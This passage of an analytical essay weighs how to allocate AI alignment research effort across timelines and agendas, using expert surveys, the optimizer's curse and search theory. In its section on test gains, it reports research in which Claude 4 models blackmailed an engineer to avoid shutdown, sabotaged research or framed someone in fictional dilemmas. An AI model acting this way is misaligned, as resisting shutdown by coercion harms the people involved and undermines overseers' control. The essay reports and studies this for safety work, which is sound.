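Uncertainty about the deadline also affects how much to explore. In the earlier example where payoffs accrue in every period, an unknown option with probability *p* of success was worth trying first if more than (1 − *p*)/*p* periods remained. Both totals in that comparison grow in proportion to the number of periods, so when that number is uncertain, the decision depends on its average. With one-year periods, the average here is 9 years, so options with more than a 10 percent chance of success are worth trying first. Planning for the median would raise that threshold to 14 percent, and planning for the two-year case would raise it to 33 percent. A modest chance of a long wait raises the average, which makes exploring considerably more attractive.

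### Why early scenarios may deserve extra weight

The double weight in the example stands for leverage, and people have tried to estimate how large that weight should be. In an early attempt, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years.

Cotton-Barratt favours "soon" for two main reasons: fewer people will have had a chance to help, which is also Delaney's reason, and it is easier to see what will be useful in a world that still resembles the present one.

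Having fewer people on a problem makes each one matter more because of diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt suggests that the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that the problem will receive before the deadline. Comparing the soon case *S* with the later case *L* gives

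value of soon work / value of later work = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*),

where *p* is the probability of the case and *n* measures how relevant work done today will be to it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although they thought AI was much less likely to come soon, an extra unit of work on that case was about three times as valuable.

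But the guesses varied so much that combining the lowest for every ratio gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives about 150. The calculation also assumes that work today does not affect how much work others do later, so Cotton-Barratt tried a second model, in which work on each problem grows exponentially and any boost today carries forward. In that model, the result depends on how much work each problem has already received, and work on the later case comes out about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results, and tentatively concluded that the field should give more attention to AI arriving soon.

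His numbers are no use for present decisions, because his "soon" runs until 2035 and so covers most of the scenarios people now argue about, but the formula still works. Suppose, again for illustration, that the field has already done the equivalent of five years' work at today's pace and continues at that pace. The total at the deadline will be 7 years' worth of work in the two-year case, 11 in the six-year case and 25 in the twenty-year case. If we weight each case by its probability divided by that total, a five-year agenda would have to be 1.9 times as valuable as a quick one. Diminishing returns alone therefore justify a figure similar to the one from counting the two-year case double. If the field kept growing, the early case would get still more weight.

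Early arrival may also be more dangerous, but the implications of that are less obvious. Delaney points out that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably lies in unusually short timelines, so anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on those. But if the overall risk is very high, Delaney argues, the worlds in which people have a decent chance of success may mostly be ones with more time, and effort could do more good there.

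Whether to focus on short or long timelines depends on where extra effort can change the outcome. Work achieves the most when success could go either way, and little when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this with an S-shaped success curve. In most cases, saving for the possibility of long timelines was not the best strategy for a funder who believes in short ones. The exceptions required several conditions at once, including a low chance of success now that would rise steeply with a few more decades of preparation. Pessimism about the next few years therefore does not by itself justify working on later scenarios.

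### The case for later scenarios

Forethought points out that a longer wait gives the field time to grow. The effective altruism community, which has supported much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by roughly two to six. But governments and other funders would probably be doing more by then, which would leave fewer good opportunities for everyone else.

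Forethought also asks how good the future would be if an AI takeover were avoided. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the world is likely to go badly anyway, for example because a handful of people have seized control. Two contributors made separate estimates for full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Each multiplied together four probabilities, all on the assumption that there is no AI takeover:

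- the world avoids an extreme concentration of power;
- it avoids other catastrophes, such as a major war or an engineered pandemic;
- people with good enough values have influence;
- they manage to work out what those values require and to reach agreements with others.

One contributor estimated the value of the future at 0.21 for the 2027 timeline and 0.27 for the 2035 timeline. The other estimated 0.044 and 0.068. By these estimates, the future is worth about 30 to 50 percent more on the 2035 timeline. Leaving aside which date is likelier, a person should aim at 2027 only if their work would reduce the risk of takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it would in 2035.

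These estimates are very rough. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short timeline look best. The estimates also make little difference to the illustrative case. With one contributor's numbers, the five-year agenda has to be 1.8 times as valuable as a quick one, and with the other's, 1.7 times. Without any adjustment, the figure was 1.9. This assumes that the 2-, 6- and 20-year cases take the values for 2027, 2035 and 2045, and that effort in the two-year case again counts double.

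Forethought advises funders to aim at later scenarios than researchers should, closer to 2035. If full automation came by the end of 2027, the shortage would probably be of people who already understand the problem. Someone who does can start immediately, and might well reduce the risk by more than the extra 30 to 50 percent required. Finding good uses for tens of billions of dollars quickly is much harder, because new organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train.

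The advice to funders concerns which scenarios to aim for and doesn't imply that they should delay spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who thinks alignment is hard should spend about 35 percent of its capital each year this decade if its median date is 2030, but around 5 or 6 percent if it is 2050.

### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

Hedging means giving early scenarios somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more. He compares a minister who picks a convenient timeline to a mayor who hears the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

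Betting on short timelines means acting as though transformative AI will come early and doing little to prepare for other scenarios. Ord worries that people working on the transition to advanced AI may have started doing this. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see what everyone is working on, and his evidence is mainly that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones. Pleas are a poor guide to how many people work on each, so his evidence is a reason to count those people, but it doesn't prove that the balance is wrong.

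The illustrative case gives a rough idea of when hedging becomes betting. Suppose 100 researchers split into separate groups, each preparing for one of the three cases, and the chance of success in each case rises with the logarithm of the number of people on it. The best split is then proportional to each case's probability multiplied by how much success in it matters. If success matters equally in all three, the best split is 30 people on the two-year case, 40 on the six-year case and 30 on the twenty-year case. If it matters twice as much in the two-year case as in the others, the split is about 46, 31 and 23. A field with 90 people on the two-year case would be betting, because only ten would be preparing for cases that together are 70 percent likely.

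Work for short timelines can't be neatly separated from work for long ones, because it is often useful later as well. Forethought notes that people who do direct work for short timelines form a research community, which could turn to other problems if there is more time. But it also thinks some work for long timelines has to start now. Ord lists founding a field, building an organisation, doing foundational research and finishing a PhD among the projects that take years to produce benefits. He guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

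A bet on early arrival can also damage the field's reputation if the predicted date passes without incident. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, as a firm prediction. They had to explain in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they "cannot confidently predict a specific year". Ord expects some people will still treat the whole concern as discredited if nothing happens by the end of 2027, which would make it harder to get people to listen in the years when the danger might be greater.

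Cotton-Barratt argues that researchers with little time may have to assume a particular kind of AI so that they have a solution for at least some cases, whereas more time would allow a more comprehensive approach. A field that chooses its agendas on the bet that AI will arrive early may therefore be betting on those assumptions too.

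## Ranking the agendas and testing how far the ranking can be trusted

To choose between those assumptions, researchers have to rank the agendas that depend on them. For the ranking to be useful, they need to estimate the probability that an agenda's method works on the models available for testing, and the probability that this success carries over to much stronger models. Multiplying the two gives the agenda's promise. They also need to estimate how much work remains, because that determines the chance of finishing in time.

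In this example with invented numbers, the leading agenda changes depending on what one counts:

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working on today's models | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Chance that success carries over | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Promise | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Chance of finishing in time | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a usable method in time | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Agenda A gives better results today, Agenda B has more promise, and A leads again once the deadline is taken into account. Experiments can settle only the first of these comparisons. The last assumes that A has a 0.25 chance of carrying over, but nobody can yet measure that chance well enough to tell 0.25 from 0.15. At 0.15, A's chance of producing a usable method in time would be 0.11, slightly below B's.

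The chance of carrying over is so uncertain because it depends on assumptions about future systems, and some agendas need many of them to be true. Arb Research lists about ten for iterative alignment, including that AI develops fairly smoothly and that training a model towards wanted behaviour also steers it away from unwanted behaviour. If an agenda needed five independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent. Two researchers who differ only slightly on each assumption could therefore disagree widely about the agenda.

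### How researchers rate the agendas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has tried to produce a ranking by asking experts. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. For each sub-area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

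- Importance: solving the sub-area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They call it "promise", but it is not a probability, and the survey did not ask how likely each sub-area was to produce a usable method. They left out 29 sub-areas that had too few ratings.

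The top score went to forecasting which new capabilities appear as models grow. Tests for dangerous abilities also did well, including tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and tests for deception. Most of this work detects danger rather than making a model behave as intended. The five agendas described at the start do not match the survey's categories exactly, but these are the closest sub-areas:

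| Agenda and closest sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.4 | 32 |
| Mechanistic interpretability: feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 60 |
| Unlearning and other targeted changes to behaviour | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.0 | 67 |
| Iterative alignment: training on feedback from AI | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.7 | 69 |

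These ranks depend heavily on how the survey divides up the field. Within interpretability, feature and circuit analysis came 60th, but validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th. The ranks also depend on how the ratings are combined. Access control, which includes limiting who can access a model, came 44th but would have been joint third on importance alone.

Some averages also hide sharp disagreement. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis. Their ratings averaged 3.43, with a variance of 2.95, which is very high for a five-point scale. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, for example, would produce both figures. Most of that group would think the work matters, and a few would think it hardly matters at all.

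Different people rated different sub-areas, so a high score may partly reflect generous raters. O'Brien and colleagues first invited researchers who had written important papers in each sub-area, and respondents then chose which categories to rate. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents favoured their own work. But specialists were not always generous. Ten people rated training on AI feedback, and it still came 69th.

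The survey also asks about two years and $10 million, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts slower or more expensive research at a disadvantage. The ranking may therefore help someone who has already decided to fund near-term work, but it can't justify that decision.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports an older survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. The survey covered the field's prospects as well as its favourite agendas. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), followed by practical methods such as further training and removing deception, then using AI to solve alignment, and last theoretical work.

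The survey asked people how strongly they agreed with statements beginning "I think", then asked them to predict how the community would answer. Respondents accurately predicted how the community ranked the agendas. They generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. So they could rank an agenda highly without expecting it to be enough.

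Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability were popular because, in the short term, progress on them is easier to see and measure and brings more prestige. Their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches, so it has a stake in that explanation. But opinions about interpretability have certainly shifted since. Google DeepMind's team now treats complete reverse-engineering as only one of several bets, and Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

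Researchers also disagree about the larger picture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a survey of experts, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two people who have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso should rank iterative alignment highly, while someone who expects current strategies to fail needs an agenda that rests on different assumptions.

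Some of the apparent disagreement may come from ambiguous wording in the questions. One commenter on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* said their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how they interpreted the terms.

### What agreement among experts can show

Asking more experts helps when each makes different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. It does not help with mistakes they all make. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical expert's estimate of an agenda's promise contains an individual error of about 0.15 and a shared error of about 0.10. The shared error might arise because everyone relies on experiments with the same present-day models. The average of *N* estimates then has a typical error of

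√(0.10² + 0.15²/*N*).

This is 0.18 for one expert, 0.11 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. Even with thousands of experts, it would not fall below 0.10.

Alignment researchers probably share many of their errors. In free-text answers summarised in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents described a small, insular community in which a few prominent thinkers have too much influence. They also worried about the lack of objective ways to measure whether research has an impact.

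Weather forecasters learn how reliable they are by checking thousands of predictions against the weather, but alignment researchers cannot check predictions about systems that do not exist yet. Agreement among these researchers is good evidence about how methods perform on current models, what the main obstacles are, and perhaps what another $10 million would achieve. It is much weaker evidence that a method will work on future systems. Expert rankings can also change as work proceeds, as they did in the wartime atomic bomb programme.

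### When a gain appears only on the test

Experiments avoid some of the problems with expert opinion, but a good result can still exaggerate an agenda's promise. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of fixing this behavior.

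They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on situations like those in the test. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI refused to misbehave in similar situations, the rate fell only to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also gave good ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

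Ranking this method only on the fall from 22 percent to 1 percent would place it too high, because training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which looked for problems in other kinds of situation. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training examples it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

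Training the model to give advice worked better. In the training examples, the AI helped a user think through an ethical dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. The advice examples matched the improvement from the largest set of test-like examples with only 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

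The same experiments show how easily a team could underrate a good method after a quick trial of a weak version. The last step in preparing the advice examples was to have Claude rewrite each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. A team that had skipped it would have seen little improvement on the original 22 percent and might have given up on the method.

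Techniques also carry over more easily to a different test than to a much stronger model. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The company has since used the techniques in its larger models and seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence about how well the techniques scale. They say the techniques may become less effective as models improve.

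Identical alignment training can also lead two models to adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Methods that rely on a model's written reasoning weaken as models learn to solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Why the top-ranked agenda is probably overrated

Even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one will usually be too high. An agenda can rank first because it is good, because its estimate is too high, or both. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Suppose ten agendas all have a true promise of 0.10, and each estimate is typically off by 0.05 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 0.18 on average, although its agenda is no better than the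 others.

The standard correction is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options:

adjusted estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average), where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

Here *s* is the typical real difference between an agenda and the average, and *e* is the typical error in an estimate. If *s* and *e* are equal, *w* is one half and each estimate moves halfway to the average.

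Suppose the two leading agendas have estimated promise of 0.30 and 0.20, and the average across agendas is 0.10. Moving each estimate halfway to the average (*w* = 0.5) gives 0.20 and 0.15, so the leader's advantage shrinks from 1.5 times to 1.33 times. With weaker evidence and a *w* of 0.2, the estimates become 0.14 and 0.12, and the advantage shrinks to 1.17 times. The leader remains the best guess in both cases, but there is less reason to favor it heavily over the runner-up.

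A shorter horizon tends to make this problem worse because there is less time to test each agenda. The errors are larger, so the estimates should move further towards the average.

If some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the order. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the top sub-area got its perfect score for importance from only three people. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third, and a 3 would have put it sixth.

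The table below shows the top six scores adjusted for the number of ratings behind them. Each score moves towards 13.7, the average for all 76 sub-areas. The original score keeps an illustrative weight, *w*, of *n*/(*n* + 4), where *n* is the average number of ratings per question, so a score with four ratings moves halfway to the average and one with 16 moves a fifth of the way.

| Sub-area | Ratings per question | Published score | Adjusted score |
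|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities | 3.5 | 21.3 | 17.2 |
| Tests for weapons-related abilities | 3 | 20.2 | 16.5 |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4 | 20.2 | 16.9 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Tests for hacking abilities | 4 | 19.1 | 16.4 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 18.6 | 17.6 |

Monitoring AI agents moves from fourth to first, and detecting hidden capabilities moves from sixth to second. A different formula might give another order, so the new order is not a better ranking of the field. But the gap between the highest and lowest of these six scores shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.4, and a gap that small is a weak basis for choosing one agenda over the rest.

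### Why some ranking is still necessary

Giving every agenda an equal share because the ranking is uncertain would still require somebody to judge what counts as a separate agenda. The survey lists debate as one sub-area and divides the mathematical theory of deep learning into four. Equal shares would give that theory four times as much as debate, even though all four of its sub-areas scored far lower. Funders and researchers cannot avoid such judgements, and an explicit ranking at least lets other people criticise them.

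Evidence too weak to order the leading agendas may still be enough to separate them from the weakest ones. The lowest-scoring sub-area in the survey, which studies the mathematics of how networks learn during training, received only three ratings per question. The same adjustment raises its score from 4.7 to 9.8, still well below the leading six, which score 16 to 18. The raters would have to be badly wrong for this sub-area to belong among the leading six, at least for a funder with $10 million to spend over two years.

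Researchers already use evidence in this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders because they had done poorly on practical tasks, as the team explains in a recent report listed by Arb Research. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can understand. The team did not need a complete ranking of alignment agendas to make that decision.

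Low ratings alone are a weaker reason to drop an agenda, especially if the raters had a different time horizon in mind. Berg and colleagues warn against concluding from their survey that everyone should abandon theory for interpretability. A theoretical agenda may deserve a low score in a survey about the next two years because it could achieve little in that time, but still be worth pursuing if we turn out to have twenty years.

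## Dividing a fixed amount of effort among agendas

Even if researchers knew exactly how promising each agenda was, they would still have to decide how many people should work on each. The hundredth person to join the most promising agenda will probably add less than the first did, so at some point the next person would achieve more on the second-best agenda, even though it is less likely to work.

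People who search for things at sea have the same problem. During the Second World War, a US Navy research group studied how to find enemy submarines. One of its members, Bernard Koopman, worked out the best way to divide a limited amount of searching among several areas. His 1946 report was confidential, but he published a reworked version (Koopman, 1957). *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists some of the operations that have since used the theory, including the 1966 search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain.

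### The search-theory rule

To apply the theory to alignment, suppose that at most one agenda is viable, meaning that enough work on it would give a usable method. The promise of agenda *i* is the probability *p*ᵢ that it is the viable one. If it is viable, effort *x*ᵢ succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*x*ᵢ). One unit of effort therefore gives a viable agenda a 63 percent chance of success, and a second unit raises that to 86 percent. Koopman's searches had diminishing returns of this kind because a searcher on a partly random course spends more and more time over water it has already covered.

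The field's overall chance of success is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*x*ᵢ)) over all the agendas. A little extra effort on agenda *i* raises that sum at the rate *p*ᵢe^(−*x*ᵢ), which is the agenda's marginal return. Whenever a funded agenda has a lower marginal return than another agenda, the field can improve its chances by moving some effort across. It should therefore fund the leader alone until the leader's marginal return has fallen to the runner-up's, which happens when

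*x*₁ = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂).

From then on it should fund both equally, until their marginal return has fallen to that of the third agenda, and so on.

Take three agendas with invented promise of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves a 0.3 chance that none of them works. B enters when total effort passes ln 2, or 0.69. C enters when A has received 1.39 units and B 0.69, a total of 2.08. After that, each agenda gets a third of any further effort. The table compares the best split with two simpler policies:

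| Total effort | Best split (A, B, C) | Chance of success with the best split | With everything on A | With equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2.08 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5.08 | 47%, 33%, 20% | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Dividing effort equally among agendas is much worse than the best split when effort is scarce, but nearly as good when effort is plentiful. With plentiful effort, putting all of it into the most promising agenda makes the chance of success about a third lower than it would be under the best split.

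Less time therefore favours concentration. If the field supplies one unit of effort a year, A should get all of it for the first eight months, but less than half of the total over five years. The length of this initial period depends on how much more promising A is than the runner-up. If A's promise is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.20, the runner-up should start receiving effort after 0.22 units, which is less than three months. By the end of the first year, it should have received 39 percent of the effort.

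Nobody needs to know the deadline to follow the rule. Search theorists call a plan that follows it uniformly optimal, because it gives the highest possible chance of success by whatever time the search stops. An earlier deadline cuts the plan short without changing its first steps. Two funders who agree on how promising each agenda is should therefore do the same thing this year, even if one expects transformative AI in two years and the other in twenty.

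That conclusion only holds if people can move freely between agendas. A researcher who changes agendas may need months to learn the new one, and Richardson lists the effort of switching between regions among the problems that were still intractable in search theory in 1986.

### Adjusting the rule

*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives Koopman's solution for dividing a search at sea between two areas. A smaller area takes less searching to cover, so the searcher starts with the area that has more probability per square mile, even if the target is more likely to be in the other one.

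Some agendas also make faster progress than others. If B in the example above advanced three times as fast as A for the same effort, its marginal return would start at 0.6, compared with 0.4 for A. The field should then begin with B, although A has twice the promise. After 0.14 units, it should add A and give A three quarters of the remaining effort, because B needs only a third as much effort for the same progress.

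The point at which B should start receiving effort also depends on the assumption that at most one agenda is viable. If A and B could both work, independently of each other, that point rises from 0.69 to 0.98 units of total effort, because work on B is redundant whenever A succeeds.

A harder problem is that the field may misjudge how promising its agendas are. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows that the best search plan according to the searcher's probabilities can do worse than another plan at finding the actual target. The searcher's chance of success still approaches certainty as the search continues, provided the searcher had not ruled out the target's location.

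In the three-agenda example, if the field ranks A and B in the wrong order, it has a 0.10 chance of success after 0.69 units, compared with 0.20 under the right ranking. After 5.08 units, the chances are 0.57 and 0.59. With a short horizon, the best plan therefore depends more on the ranking, and a mistake in the ranking lowers the chance of success by more.

When experts disagree, planners usually average the experts' probabilities and plan from the result. Hong also considers making a plan for each expert and averaging the plans. This second approach finds the target more often in Hong's example because one expert was 99 percent sure of the right location, and averaging the plans gave that confidence more influence. It would have done worse if that expert had been wrong, so the example is only a weak reason to prefer it.

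The rule also assumes that whoever applies it knows how much effort each agenda already receives. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. Each scientist joined the project where they would add most. As Muldoon and Weisberg reduced the number of colleagues each scientist could see, more scientists chose the easier project, until nobody worked on the harder one.

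De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought Koopman's curve fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit elsewhere, and extended the theory to other curves. The choice of curve can change the best division of effort. *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research* treats logarithmic returns as a reasonable simplification. Under logarithmic returns, the best shares are proportional to promise, as in the earlier split between timelines, so the three agendas would get 57, 29 and 14 percent whether the field had two years or twenty. A shorter horizon would then be no reason to concentrate. Logarithmic returns can't be right for very small amounts of effort, where the logarithm falls without limit, but they might describe an agenda that already has a good number of people.

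### When a small effort achieves nothing

All of these curves are steepest at the start, but an agenda might yield almost nothing until it has enough people and then improve quickly.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than building models, so they all use it. They have not found the structure, because only model-building could have worked.

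Using Koopman's curve, Kitcher arrives at the same rule for dividing the chemists. Suppose *N* people are available, *k* measures how quickly a method responds to each added person, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the promise of the better and worse methods. The better method should get (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*) people, or everyone if that number exceeds *N*. With 100 people, *k* = 0.01, and promise of 0.4 and 0.2, the better method gets 85 people.

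His other curve is S-shaped. If a method needs *M* people to reach its full promise *p*, then *n* people have a chance of success of

*p* × (3(*n*/*M*)² − 2(*n*/*M*)³), for *n* up to *M*.

When the field has fewer than *M* people, all of them should work on the better method. With more than *M* they should divide, and with at least 2*M* they can give both methods everything they need. For two agendas with promise of 0.4 and 0.2 that each need 50 people, the chances of success are:

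| People available | All on the better agenda | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The loss from splitting is even greater if an agenda yields nothing until it has received a minimum amount of work. Suppose that minimum is 30 researcher-years, and ten researchers have five years. If they divide equally between two agendas, each agenda gets 25 researcher-years and neither yields anything. With one more year, they could bring both up to the minimum.

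Under these conditions, a short horizon favours concentrating on one agenda even if all are equally promising, which isn't true when returns diminish from the start. But if the agendas are equally promising, it doesn't matter which one the researchers choose, so a minimum scale is not a reason to choose the currently favoured one.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that society should generally run several projects on any problem worth pursuing, unless the advantages of scale outweigh those of diversification.

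### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

There is little direct evidence about which curve alignment research follows. The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked what an extra $10 million would achieve in each sub-area. This gives only one point on each curve, so it can't show whether a second $10 million would achieve more or less than the first.

Returns should diminish within an agenda if people do the most worthwhile work first. Cotton-Barratt uses that as one possible assumption when modelling the benefit of extra work in a field. But some methods may need a minimum amount of effort before they achieve much. The advice training that Kutasov and colleagues tested achieved very little without its last step, which a very small team might never have reached.

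In *Scientific Collaboration*, Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015) model competing research groups and find that slightly more efficient groups can be much more successful, sometimes with increasing returns to each extra member. However, their model rewards whichever group finishes first, so part of a larger group's advantage may come from beating its rivals. That part doesn't help a field that only needs some group to succeed.

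In 2023, alignment researchers debated online whether they "stack", meaning whether a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter the time. The researcher who began the discussion thought they mostly don't, because skilled newcomers with their own vision of the problem tended to start new agendas, and helpers might double an established leader's speed but probably not do much more. The researcher had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to pursue one direction together, but all had failed.

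The same researcher offered a deliberately crude model in which every agenda succeeds after exactly 30 years of work. In this model, starting more agendas would not bring success any sooner.

One reader replied that completion times are uncertain. If each project takes 30 years on average, but an unfinished project is equally likely to finish in any given year, the first of ten independent projects will finish after three years on average, which is as good as perfect stacking. This result depends heavily on the assumption that projects can finish early. If none can finish in its first five years, and the average is still 30, the first of ten takes seven and a half years on average, and the chance that any of them finishes within three years drops from 63 percent to zero.

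In another reply, a reader pointed out that when a few results are enormously better than the rest, the best of many attempts can be far better than the best of a few. The reader had once simulated this and found that the best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The gain would be much smaller if outcomes followed a bell curve. The best of ten attempts would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

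This reply is most persuasive if an exceptionally good method would be worth much more than an adequate one. If the field only needs a method that works, it should care about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a 2 percent chance of success, that chance is 18 percent for ten attempts, 33 percent for twenty and 87 percent for a hundred. It grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first and then more slowly, and it slows sooner if the attempts tend to fail together. The same reader accepted that each attempt may need a minimum amount of time, which adding more attempts would not shorten.

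Both sides of this debate give some support to spreading effort across agendas. If an agenda can't make good use of more people, its marginal return falls quickly, and newcomers will achieve more elsewhere. This limit makes it harder to meet a deadline by hiring, but it is also a poor reason to move everyone to one agenda.

The discussion drew on personal experience and was mainly about people developing fundamental ideas. Another participant thought the failed attempts to get people's efforts to add up might have had more to do with project management, since a good researcher isn't necessarily good at coordinating a team. Engineering work probably divides more easily. For example, ten people can test ten monitoring systems at once, but they can't easily share the thinking behind a single new theory. An agenda such as control may therefore absorb many more people than a theoretical one before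 its returns fall.

### What uncertainty adds

Uncertainty about which agenda is best is not by itself a reason for researchers to spread out. Suppose agenda A's promise is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The field's chance of success rises in direct proportion to A's promise, so only the average matters, and the best split is the same as if everyone knew the promise to be 0.4. If every unit of effort added as much as the one before, A should get all the effort even if its promise were estimated at 0.21 and the other agenda's at 0.20, however uncertain both estimates were.

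Diminishing returns make it worthwhile to fund the runner-up. Uncertainty about how fast an agenda responds to effort can strengthen that effect. If A is equally likely to progress at 0.2 or 1.8 times the normal speed, its average speed is still normal, but a failure after some work is now also evidence that A is slow. A's marginal return therefore falls sooner, and B should start receiving effort after A has received 0.44 units instead of 0.69. Search theorists use the same kind of calculation when they are unsure how well their sensors work.

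Uncertainty also affects how effort should be divided if it brings the agendas' estimates closer together. With the earlier estimates of 0.30 and 0.20, the second-ranked agenda should start receiving effort once the total reaches 0.41 units. Correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers that threshold to 0.29 or 0.15 units, depending on which of the two corrections is used.

The field may be able to learn more before it commits to an agenda. Suppose it can complete only one of two agendas, A and B. A has a promise of 0.4. B has a 40 percent chance of having a promise of 0.5 and otherwise has a promise of 0, so its average is 0.2. Without more information, the field should choose A. If a test that takes little effort can reveal B's actual promise, the field can switch to B when the result is good and keep A when it isn't, which raises its chance of success from 0.40 to 0.44. The test wouldn't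 help if the field already knew that B's promise was 0.2, because it would choose A regardless.

That is a reason to test B, but not yet to give it a full team. A test can be worthwhile even when an agenda needs a large effort to succeed, because the test only has to provide information. A two-week trial like those at Google DeepMind might show whether thirty people should spend a year on an alignment method, even if the trial is far too small to produce one.

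## Trying approaches side by side or one after another

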